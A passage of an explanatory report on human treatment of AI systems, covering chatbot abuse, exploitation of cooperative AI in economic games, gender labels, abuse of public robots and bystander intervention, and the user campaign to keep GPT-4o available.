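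Afterwards, 12 of the 23 people who had read the "mind" description agreed that Jackie was a "warm, empathetic entity", compared with 6 of the 23 who had read the other. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. The "mind" group did rate Jackie significantly higher as a companion they could feel in tune with, although their ratings were still low. The effect of a description can apparently last through a short, pleasant conversation. Banks and Li did not measure abuse, however, and their participants had no task to complete. A run of wrong answers might have erased the effect.

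### Which claims survive

The evidence does not support a general claim that seeming human either protects a system from abuse or causes it. Human likeness did not predict insults in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, and it provoked no extra aggression in Brendel and colleagues' experiment when the chatbot worked properly. In the Cleverbot conversations, seeming human was linked to abuse, but the link does not establish what caused the abuse.

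Several experiments with different robots and descriptions found that people disapprove slightly more of mistreating a machine if they have read that it can think or feel. This is the best-supported of the narrower claims, but it concerns opinions rather than behavior. In the one experiment that also gave people a chance to humiliate the robot, those who had read that it had a mind treated it no better.

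There is also good evidence that errors frustrate people and that frustration leads to abuse. Human likeness plausibly softens the worst language, but only one experiment supports this. The idea that people who feel threatened treat a system more harshly if it seems to have a mind is even more tentative, because it depends on a correlation in a study of mild punishments.

A maker therefore has little reason to try to protect its chatbot by saying that it has feelings. The statement might make users disapprove of abuse a little more, but no experiment here shows that they would abuse the chatbot less. It could also mislead users about what the chatbot is, and some might become unhealthily attached to it.

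## Exploiting cooperative AI, and the effect of a gender label

A user can exploit an AI system politely and without disliking it, so experiments on insults can't show how often users exploit AI systems or which personas make exploitation more likely.

Economists study exploitation with simple games in which people play for real money. In the best known, the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used these payoffs, with each point worth two cents:

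| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | Both get 70 | Participant gets 0, partner gets 100 |
| Participant defects | Participant gets 100, partner gets 0 | Both get 30 |

Defecting always earns a participant more points than cooperating, but if both players defect, they get 30 points each instead of the 70 each they would get by both cooperating. A participant who expects the partner to cooperate can exploit them by defecting, which earns the participant 100 points instead of 70 and leaves the partner with none. A participant who expects the partner to defect would get nothing by cooperating, so they may defect out of distrust. Researchers separate these motives by asking participants to predict their partner's choice. They can be surer of exploitation than of distrust, because a selfish player would also defect if they expected their partner to.

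### Nine experiments

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with almost 2,000 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played against either an anonymous human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

The first four experiments used the Trust game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves and none for the first player. Chicken resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that players get nothing if they both defect. In Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner earns less than cooperating, so a player gains nothing by exploiting them.

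| Game | People making the choice | Expected cooperation from a human / an AI | Cooperated with a human / an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 201 | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust, second player | 150 | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a human would, but they were less willing to cooperate with it. The clearest evidence comes from second players in the Trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated. Three-quarters of them cooperated in return when the partner was a human, but only a third did when it was an AI.

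The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are weaker. Karpus and colleagues tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted, and both results would fall just short of statistical significance in a standard two-sided test. The small gap in Stag Hunt suggests that people wanted the money and weren't mainly trying to beat a machine.

Four more experiments repeated the Trust game and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI. People still exploited it in the Trust game, but cooperation in Chicken rose, perhaps partly because the pandemic had made people more cautious.

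The ninth experiment tested how people respond to kindness. The partner took a risk that could not earn it any extra money, and the participant then either split the resulting $2 evenly or kept it all. In groups of about 50 people each, 43% of those paired with a human shared the money, compared with 22% of those paired with an AI. Those who kept everything felt less guilty when their partner was an AI than when it was a human.

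This pattern may be partly cultural. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan for *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. In the Trust game, 66% repaid a human and 56% repaid an AI. This gap is much smaller than the American one and could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was almost identical, at 41% and 42%. People who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6.

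In another laboratory study, *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found that people treated human and artificial partners no differently when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma once. When they played a limited number of rounds, they cooperated less with the artificial agent than with a human and were more likely to exploit it.

### Helpful and forgiving personas

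Karpus and colleagues warn that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and lawmakers publicise that it is benevolent by default. A company that advertises its assistant as endlessly helpful and forgiving takes this risk, because it gives users good reason to think they can exploit it without consequences.

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a partner before each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Partners were either humans or language models with a cooperative, selfish or fair persona. The fair agents weighed their own interests against the common good and occasionally broke their promises.

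People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other humans. They exploited the cooperative agents, cooperating with them significantly less, even though these agents consistently kept their word and participants rated them as more likeable and trustworthy than human partners.

The personas differed in both what they wrote and how they played, so it isn't clear that broken promises made people more cooperative. A shop therefore shouldn't conclude that its chatbot should break promises. A safer option would be a friendly chatbot that makes few promises, keeps them, and doesn't negotiate on price.

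Retaliation can make exploitation unprofitable. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, gave 234 people, each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. Someone who defected against a cooperative partner earned 37. After each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. The expected earnings depend on how forgiving the partner is:

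| Participant's strategy | Partner forgives everything | Partner never cooperates again after a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 150 |
| Always defect | 185 | 105 |

The AI partner in this experiment was GPT-5.2, which usually began by cooperating and then responded in kind. Without chat, people cooperated in only 49% of rounds, so the possibility of retaliation wasn't enough by itself to keep cooperation high. When they could chat with the AI once before each game, they cooperated in 84% of rounds. Chatting before every round made almost no further difference, and people who did so cooperated slightly more with the AI than others did with a human. Chatting may have helped by making clear that the AI would cooperate with people who cooperated with it.

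These comparisons aren't perfect, because Anwar and Georgalos ran the AI sessions without chat at a different university from the other AI sessions, and people had two minutes to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds with a human. However, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* also found high cooperation with an AI that communicates. In that 2023 experiment, about 60% to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperating and then did so, whether the partner was human or AI.

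People may be less generous towards machines even when they can punish them. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (2025), Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play in groups of four, contributing to a common pot over 20 rounds. All the players were human, but some believed their partners were machines, and those people contributed less. Allowing players to punish one another raised contributions overall but did not close the gap, which disappeared only when players could both reward and punish.

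This may be because people test how little they can give. When only rewards were available, those who thought they were playing with machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, but not when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

An operator can retaliate by refusing further discounts or suspending an account. But a chatbot that keeps no memory of a customer after the conversation ends can't respond to what the customer did last time, so a user who knows this has little reason to fear retaliation from it.

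### Who receives the AI's earnings

An AI has no use for money, so taking its points in a game may not harm anyone, and participants who do so may have noticed this. When people exploit a real AI product, the operator or another customer usually bears the loss.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines differed widely in how they treated the machine's earnings. Some gave the earnings to a person, while others paid them to nobody or didn't mention them. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were substantially more generous to a machine, and returned its favours more, if they knew a human would receive its earnings.

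In one game, people decided how much money to send to a machine. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, telling them that a person would collect the money almost doubled their willingness to share, compared with telling them nothing. People who were told nothing tended to assume whatever suited them.

In *Exploiting the machine*, people exploited an artificial agent more than a human partner, even though the agent acted on behalf of a human. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes similar research in which people were less fair and cooperative when an AI made decisions for someone else. People may also feel less sympathy for an institution than for a person. In two of the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, people learned that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and they were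 still keen to exploit it in the Trust game.

This suggests that a small bakery, for example, could have its chatbot truthfully mention that the owner pays for every refund. That might restrain customers more than giving the chatbot a sympathetic personality, though none of these experiments compared the two approaches.

### Small stakes and real products

Participants in Karpus and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma gained 60 cents by exploiting their partner. One can reasonably object that this reveals little about real products. Being kind to a stranger is easy when it costs 60 cents. If people became more selfish towards humans at higher stakes, the difference in how they treat humans and AI might shrink. Cheating a real company also takes more effort than choosing a symbol on a screen, and can have legal consequences.

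Anwar and Georgalos paid more, an average of £14.89 including a £5 attendance fee. But their experiment also involved repeated games and chat, so it can't isolate the effect of the stakes.

The objection is a good reason not to use the percentages as forecasts. A shop can't infer from the Trust game that two-thirds of its customers will cheat its chatbot. But the objection is a weaker reason to dismiss the difference between human and AI partners, since people in both groups played for the same small sums. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to autonomous vehicles than to human drivers. Customers also exploited Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, though that trial had no human seller for comparison.

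### Female and male labels

A persona can affect whether people exploit a system by changing what they expect of it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the United Kingdom play the Prisoner's Dilemma with a series of partners. A label described each partner as a human or an AI, and as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender.

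Overall, people cooperated with AI partners almost as often as with humans (47.8% and 50.7%). Their reasons for defecting differed more. They had expected their partner to cooperate in 41% of their defections against an AI, compared with 30% of those against a human.

Gender made a larger difference. Exploitation accounted for 48.6% of defections against female partners and 18.4% of those against male partners. The rest, 51.4% and 81.6%, came from people who expected their partner to defect. These figures combine human and AI partners, and they leave out everyone who cooperated. Converting them to shares of all decisions gives a fuller picture:

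| Participant's decision | Female partner | Male partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 59% | 40% |
| Defected, expecting cooperation (exploitation) | 20% | 11% |
| Defected, expecting defection (distrust) | 21% | 49% |

A female label therefore attracted both more cooperation and more exploitation. The likely reason is that people expected female partners to cooperate 73% of the time and male partners 40%. Among people who expected cooperation, about 28% defected whether the partner was labelled female or male. Participants seem to have been no more willing to exploit a female partner, but they more often believed they had the opportunity.

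Evidence is mixed on whether these effects are stronger for AI than for humans. People cooperated less with female AI than with female humans (55.0% compared with 62.2%), and exploitation was most common with female AI. But the difference in cooperation was the only significant one among the four gender labels, and could be a chance result. Bazazi and colleagues write in their summary that people distrusted male AI more than male humans, but in their detailed results, distrust was most common with male humans.

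The experiment also doesn't show that a maker could prevent exploitation by avoiding a female persona. People exploited non-binary partners in about 22% of decisions, slightly more often than female ones. Every AI had a gender label, even if it was only that the AI didn't identify with a gender, so there was no unlabelled AI for comparison.

### Sexual harassment of feminine assistants

Money games can't measure sexual harassment, which doesn't depend on the system's cooperation in the same way. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, searched 600,000 conversations with American customers for abusive keywords. They found abuse, mostly sexually explicit, in about 5% of the material. They also cite higher figures from earlier work, 11% in a 2008 study and 30% in an undated estimate.

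All these figures predate today's chatbots, and they don't show that harassment has declined, because the systems and methods differed. Cercas Curry and Rieser also counted a broad range of remarks as harassment, from sexual insults to questions such as "Are you gay?" Zeng and colleagues' much lower estimate for 2023 isn't comparable either, because it counts individual messages and includes non-sexual mistreatment.

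None of these figures shows how much a feminine persona contributes. The cases of Tay, Zo and Lee Luda don't show this either, because none of them had a masculine version for comparison.

Even if a feminine persona doesn't attract more harassment, the assistant's replies may matter. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite a UNESCO report arguing that submissive or flirtatious replies from such assistants reinforce the idea that women are subservient. When the researchers asked 472 crowdworkers to rate how appropriate possible replies to abuse were, polite refusals scored highest, while flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest. In 2018, however, Microsoft's Cortana politely refused only 17% of the time, and Amazon's Alexa 2%. The ratings don't show whether a polite refusal would make a harasser stop.

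## Robots in public places: backstories, roles and bystanders

Unlike an insult to a chatbot, a kick can break a robot, and a damaged robot can hurt people nearby. A robot's operator also has less control over who encounters it. People choose to open a companion app, but a pedestrian who comes across a delivery robot never agreed to use it and may not know what it is for. Other people are often watching, and they may encourage an attacker or intervene.

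In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) take their definition of robot abuse from Brščić and colleagues. The definition covers physical violence and persistent offensive behaviour that "violates the robot's role" or its humanlike or animal-like nature. Under this definition, people can abuse a delivery robot without touching it, by repeatedly standing in its way.

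### A name and a backstory

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, tested whether a backstory makes people reluctant to hit a robot. The 101 participants did not know in advance what the task would be. Each watched a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that looks and moves like an insect. The toy ran around for some participants and stayed still for others. The experimenter then fixed it to a board with a hidden magnet, handed over a mallet and told the participant to strike it.

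Before the instruction, some participants read that the robot was called Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the lab for months, got out of the building the week before and behaved oddly ever since. The remaining participants read no backstory.

The researchers measured hesitation, the time between the end of the instruction and the blow. They counted a refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation they had recorded. People hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds before hitting Frank, 6.1 seconds before hitting the object with a history, and 3.5 seconds if they had read no story. These differences are fragile, because the researchers tested only for the direction they had predicted, and both would fall short of significance in a two-sided test. The effect is much clearer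 for robots that stayed still:

| | Still robot | Moving robot |
|---|---|---|
| With a story | 6.45 seconds | 5.05 seconds |
| Without a story | 2.58 seconds | 4.44 seconds |

The story made no significant difference for moving robots. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked insects, or that the toy's simple movements fell short of what the story led them to expect. Contrast theory predicts a similar disappointment with chatbots.

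The story about the unnamed object worked about as well as Frank's, so a name wasn't necessary. No group received a name without a story, so the experiment can't show whether a name alone would have any effect.

Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire on empathy. Those who scored high on *empathic concern*, a tendency to feel compassion for others, had hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for the rest. When the robot was still, empathic concern correlated with longer hesitation among people who had read a story (0.37) but not among those who hadn't (−0.12). This helps to rule out some other explanations. People might pause because they think a robot with a story is expensive, or because an order to hit "Frank" is confusing, but neither should affect compassionate people more than others. One participant sympathised with the robot because both had been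 at the lab for only a few months.

A delay of a few seconds would not protect a robot from someone who has already decided to kick it. The participants also knew the robot's story only because a researcher had given it to them. Most people who pass a robot in the street have never heard its story, so an operator that wants a backstory to protect its robot has to tell it to strangers within a few seconds.

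### One robot on two kinds of ward

Hospital staff have much longer to get to know a robot, though they don't usually choose it either. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, observed how people in one hospital responded to an autonomous delivery robot. Staff in the post-partum units, which care for new mothers, made it part of their work and their social life, while staff in the medical units resisted it.

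The robot, TUG, was a box-shaped machine that announced its arrival aloud. *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes a worker on the post-natal ward who called it "my buddy". A member of the nursing staff on the cancer ward, who was on the phone when it arrived, threatened to "kick you in your camera" if it announced itself again. Some staff did kick it, and others felt disrespected because they stood aside for patients in the corridor and the robot didn't.

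In Scienceline's *Artificial emotional intelligence* (2013), Forlizzi says that caregivers on a cancer ward projected the stress of their surroundings onto a transport robot. Her paper with Mutlu also gives more practical reasons. Staff in the medical units needed to work without interruption, and they thought the robot made more work than it saved. Their corridors were also busy and cluttered, so the robot kept getting stuck. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot adds that emergencies were rarer in the post-natal unit, where a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen.

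The robot had the same voice, looks and job everywhere, so none of these can explain why staff on one ward liked it and staff on another kicked it. Staff weren't assigned to wards at random, so they may have differed in temperament as well as workload. The study also never varied the robot's character, so it doesn't show how much a more charming TUG would have helped on the cancer ward. But a nurse trying to hear a phone call needs the robot to be quiet, and even a friendlier voice would have interrupted. For people who have to work around a robot, how well it fits their work probably matters more than its persona. TUG's maker, Aethon, was using the findings to improve the design, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

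### Children in a shopping centre

Unlike the nurses, who had a grievance, children at a shopping complex in Osaka attacked a robot that had done nothing to annoy them. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how Brščić and colleagues sent a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2 around the building. If someone blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they refused, it went the other way. Some children blocked it on purpose, especially in groups with no adult in charge.

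A few children went much further, kicking and punching the robot, bending its joints, covering its eyes and beating its head, according to Big Think's *Children Will Lead the Crusade Against Our Robotic Masters*. Researchers interviewed 23 of these children, all under ten and 20 of them boys. About three-quarters described the robot as humanlike and 13% as a machine. Big Think slightly overstates the humanlike share by including every child who didn't call the robot a machine. Half thought their actions had been stressful or painful for the robot.

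Believing that the robot could suffer evidently didn't stop these children, which fits the mixed laboratory findings on perceived minds. But the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Those who left it alone might have been even more likely to think it could feel pain, in which case the belief would have held some children back.

The children's motives resemble those of people who test chatbots. Tan and colleagues, summarising this research, say that children abused robots for fun, out of curiosity and because other children were doing it. They add that abuse in public places often starts with harmless experiments, such as covering a sensor or hitting a bumper to see what happens. If the robot responds by politely asking a child to move, the child may continue in order to get another reaction.

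The researchers found it difficult to talk the children out of the abuse, so they had the robot move towards nearby adults instead. This brings in someone who can tell the children to stop, so it works without changing what they think of the robot. Other designers have tried to make the abuse less rewarding. One robot pulls its head and limbs into a shell and stops playing for a while, which reduced abuse if the pause was the right length. In another experiment, children obstructed a robot less often when it acted furious, but not when it showed quiet anger or scolded them. An operator might hesitate to use a furious robot in a shopping centre, since adult onlookers judge a robot harshly for fighting back.

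Groups matter because people often bully for an audience. Psychologists who study bullying among people distinguish the bully from those who join in, provide an audience, defend the victim or stay out of it. A child alone with a robot has no one to impress or copy. Adults copy one another too. While Yale researchers were preparing an experiment on robot abuse, one participant mildly mistreated a robot after seeing someone else do it. The robot had also just knocked down a structure the two people had built, so the participant had their own motive.

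### When bystanders step in

Bystanders can also protect a robot. Tan and colleagues invited people to a small conference room, supposedly to test a game for learning Braille. Each participant sat beside an actor posing as another participant, and Cozmo, a toy robot with an expressive face, was on the table. After the experimenter left, the actor began getting answers wrong and taking his frustration out on Cozmo. He started with remarks such as "stupid toy", and later lifted the robot, pushed its head down, shook it and knocked it over.

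In the 48 sessions that went to plan, participants responded in several ways:

| Response | Participants |
|---|---|
| Set the robot upright again | 45 |
| Did so in front of the actor | 38 |
| Discouraged the abuse verbally | 27 |
| Moved the robot during the task | 16 |
| Explicitly told the actor to stop | 0 |

Almost everyone helped the robot but avoided confronting the man. One participant came close by saying, "You probably shouldn't do that." Some who did nothing said it was not their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object, and one was afraid of "being judged for caring about the robot".

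Participants sometimes helped the robot for reasons other than pity. When the researchers sorted the reasons people gave, the largest group, with 18 responses, was feeling bad for the robot, and another 11 concerned right and wrong. But 44 of the 84 labelled reasons were about getting the robot to work, completing the experiment, avoiding damage, keeping the table tidy or stopping an irritating noise. One person set it upright because "I don't have robot repair money." People could protect a machine with no persona for reasons like these too, if they can see that it is useful or expensive.

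The researchers also varied Cozmo's character. For half the participants, it looked happy when they got an answer right and sad when they got one wrong, while for the other half it ignored their results. Seventeen of the 24 people with the empathetic robot said they had intervened, compared with 10 of the 24 with the indifferent one. But people were just as likely to set either robot upright, and more of them moved the indifferent one, perhaps because it seemed to have no part in the task. These self-reports are unreliable, since 19 of the people who righted the robot said they had not intervened. Nearly everyone righted the robot whichever character it had, so a more sympathetic character could hardly have raised the rate.

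When Cozmo responded to the abuse by looking sad and then shutting down for 15 seconds, people rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.6 out of 7, compared with about 5.1 when it ignored the abuse or reacted with sadness and anger. But they were no more likely to intervene. The angry noises annoyed some participants and may have made the robot seem able to look after itself.

Other robots can also influence bystanders. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes a Yale experiment in which Connolly and colleagues had a participant and an actor build structures with three Cozmo robots. When one robot made mistakes, the actor insulted it, shook it and threw it across the table. Participants were more likely to step in if the other two robots turned towards the victim and looked sad, but they reported no more empathy for the victim than the others did and rated the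 abuse no worse.

The researchers suggest that the sad robots made the actor seem like an outsider to the group, or that indifferent robots made doing nothing seem normal. When the robots looked sad, the actor remarked on it, so a simpler possible explanation is that participants who were unsure whether to speak took the remark as an opening.

According to Yale Daily News, some of the Yale participants told the actor to stop or acted before he could hurt the robot. They may have been bolder than the people in Tan's experiment because throwing a robot is more alarming than knocking it over. However, neither actor threatened the participants. Someone who finds three drunk men kicking a delivery robot at night has more to fear and may have no one to help.

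### What onlookers think of the victim

People have to see an act as mistreatment before they have a reason to stop it. Carlson (2017) found that observers saw mistreatment when the target was a robot, but not when it was a computer. Reactions also vary between onlookers. Garcia (2022) showed 417 people a video of someone abusing either a human or a small humanoid robot, with masculine or feminine cues. Viewers' distress was linked to the victim's apparent gender and to their own gender, experience of being victimised, hostile sexism and support for social hierarchies.

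Bartneck and Keijsers found that people judge the abuse of robots and the abuse of humans similarly, using unusually well-matched videos. A film studio had made a spoof video in which engineers torment a humanoid robot with a hockey stick and eventually a gun. The robot was computer animation laid over a human actor, so Bartneck and Keijsers could show the same blows landing on either the robot or the actor. They used the answers of 127 people, after excluding those who had seen the video before or thought it looked unrealistic.

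The judgments are harder to compare than the footage. Each participant saw only one kind of victim and rated each act on a scale from "forbidden" to "required". One person may call a kick "unacceptable" to mean that it is bad behaviour towards a machine, while another may use the same word for an assault. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Disapproval also doesn't guarantee that people will help. In another video study, most people thought that bullying a robot was wrong, but they were less willing to intervene than when the victim was human.

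### HitchBOT

The Canadian robot hitchBOT could not walk, so it relied on passing drivers to pick it up at the roadside. People carried it across Canada in 2014, and it later travelled in Germany and the Netherlands. Someone in Philadelphia destroyed it in August 2015, two weeks into its trip across the United States.

HitchBOT's stated purpose was to need help, and for a long time people gave it plenty. This is good evidence that a helpless, friendly character can attract protection from people who are inclined to give it. But drivers who disliked robots drove past, so the rides are little evidence of how such people would treat the robot if they met it on foot. Its survival also depended on everyone who found it alone, because a single attacker could destroy it.

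Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* suggests that hitchBOT might have fared better if it had begged for mercy. In the underlying experiments, Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University asked people to shake a robot, and they felt guiltier if it made crying sounds or sad eyes. But guilt may come too late to help the robot, and begging did not save the one in Bartneck and Hu's shock experiment. An experimenter urged those participants on, though an attacker in the street may have friends who do the same.

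### Anger at the company, the job or the machine

Nobody seems to have had a quarrel with hitchBOT's makers. Attacks on commercial robots are harder to interpret, because the attacker may be angry with the company, object to the job the robot does or just enjoy breaking things.

Some protests clearly target the company behind the robot. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets to protest plans to allow more of them on the streets. The cones stopped the cars without damaging them, which suggests that the activists weren't trying to hurt the machines, and cuter cars would have served their protest just as well.

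The motives behind more destructive attacks are less clear. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people set fire to several driverless cars belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Some may have resented Waymo or the cameras on its cars. They may also have chosen the cars because a car without a driver is easy to burn in the middle of a street and the fire makes a striking picture. If the same people also attacked ordinary cars and shops, the fires are weak evidence of how they feel about robots.

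A security robot patrolling a car park can provoke people because its job is to watch them, and most of them never asked for its protection. In 2017 a man knocked over and scratched a Knightscope K5 security robot in Mountain View, California. However, he was drunk, and Bartneck and Keijsers, who mention the attack, give no sign that he objected to surveillance. An operator could test whether the job matters by sending the same robot around the same car park, labelled "security" on some nights and "visitor information" on others.

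Delivery robots are more obviously useful, but mainly to the customer who is waiting. To everyone else on the pavement, they may be a curiosity or an obstacle. People sometimes step in front of them to see what they will do, which is closer to boundary testing than to hostility. Others may resent them for taking couriers' work. But in fieldwork in two districts of Seoul, reported in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) found that every successful delivery by a supposedly autonomous robot relied on human labour. Tipping over a delivery robot to protest on workers' behalf may therefore create more work for one of them.

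News reports can't show how common any of these motives are, or whether people attack robotaxis more often than delivery robots, because they leave out the thousands of trips on which nothing happens. Operators of robots that carry cameras could provide a better measure if they published how many people each robot passed as well as how many attacked it.

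## When attached users defend a persona

Most people who helped a mistreated robot in these experiments had met it only minutes earlier. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for months may defend it far more persistently, usually against the company that runs it.

### How attachment forms

Attachment to a chatbot tends to build over many conversations. Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 Replika users for twelve weeks and found that relationships generally formed gradually, although users differed greatly in how much they revealed about themselves. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in earlier interviews with 18 users, people valued that the chatbot seemed understanding and didn't judge them. A user who mentions a worry and gets a kind reply is likely to say more next time. After some months, the user has a history with the chatbot that would take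 just as long to build with another one.

When a chatbot has a stable persona, with the same tone and habits in every conversation, each session feels like meeting the same individual again. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who found that switching to a new model was "seriously like meeting a new person".

Some people are more inclined than others to see a chatbot as humanlike. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Those who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who did reported more effect on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers could not randomly assign the desire for company, so these links may have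 other causes.

A chatbot can attract such feelings even if its stated purpose isn't companionship. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 as a general assistant, but its persona was intimate. It laughed at jokes in the launch demonstration, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. Many users then added a character of their own. When OpenAI replaced the model, one user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

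Attached users can start to campaign when many of them face the same loss at once and can't easily go elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening service by leaving (*exit*) or by complaining in order to change it (*voice*). Lai argues that people like Rui's user had no real exit, because they saw their companion as inseparable from a model that only OpenAI ran. Psychologists also find that people often try to win back a freedom that someone has openly taken from them, a response called *reactance*.

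### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In release notes quoted in Willison's (2025) *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, OpenAI said it would retire several older models when GPT-5 launched. At the launch event, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users filled a Reddit question session with complaints, and on 8 August, according to Willison, Altman said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did. GPT-4o soon became a default option for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

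The next dispute was about a safeguard. In late September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model sometimes answered when they raised emotional subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system could switch models during such conversations. OpenAI had announced this kind of *routing* on 2 September.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could use the model inside custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. Since then, it said, it had made newer models warmer and more adjustable, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The campaign revived, but this time OpenAI removed the model.

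Developers kept access to some versions through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software use a model. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two versions of the main model on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the campaigners asked for less over time. They first asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, then to stop substituting other models for it, and later to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or at least promise not to delete them. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. By October, a petition to keep the model available had 23,930 signatures, while one asking for the weights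 had 472.

### What the campaigners wrote

Lai collected 1,482 English posts, from only 381 accounts, that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. In about 27% of the posts, people expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend, companion or source of comfort. In about 13%, they described practical dependence, such as work they had built around the model's strengths. In about 6%, they did both. Many posts were too short or vague to fit any of Lai's ten categories. People expressed attachment in two-thirds of the 611 posts that fitted at least one.

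Lai then used word lists to compare posts that mentioned a loss of choice with those that didn't. Talk of rights, consent or having a say appeared in 27.7% of the first group and 14.9% of the second. It appeared in 16 of the 31 posts that used the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief and betrayal did not differ reliably between the groups.

The link with rights is partly built into the comparison, since anyone complaining about a lost choice is already close to claiming a right to choose. The link also doesn't show that losing the choice caused the protest. But it fits reactance and suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by keeping the old model available for a while.

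Wu's study, from August 2026, is much larger. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, and runs from August 2025 to March 2026, so it includes the final retirement. A smaller relative of the disputed model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Another 27,560 posts, many of them the same ones, made at least one demand:

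| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, including routing and safety mechanisms | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying GPT-4o's users as deluded or addicted | 13% |
| Provide fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
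| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 4% |

More posts called on OpenAI to account for its actions than asked it to bring the model back. Wu has so far tested only the sorting of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, so the figures for demands are provisional.

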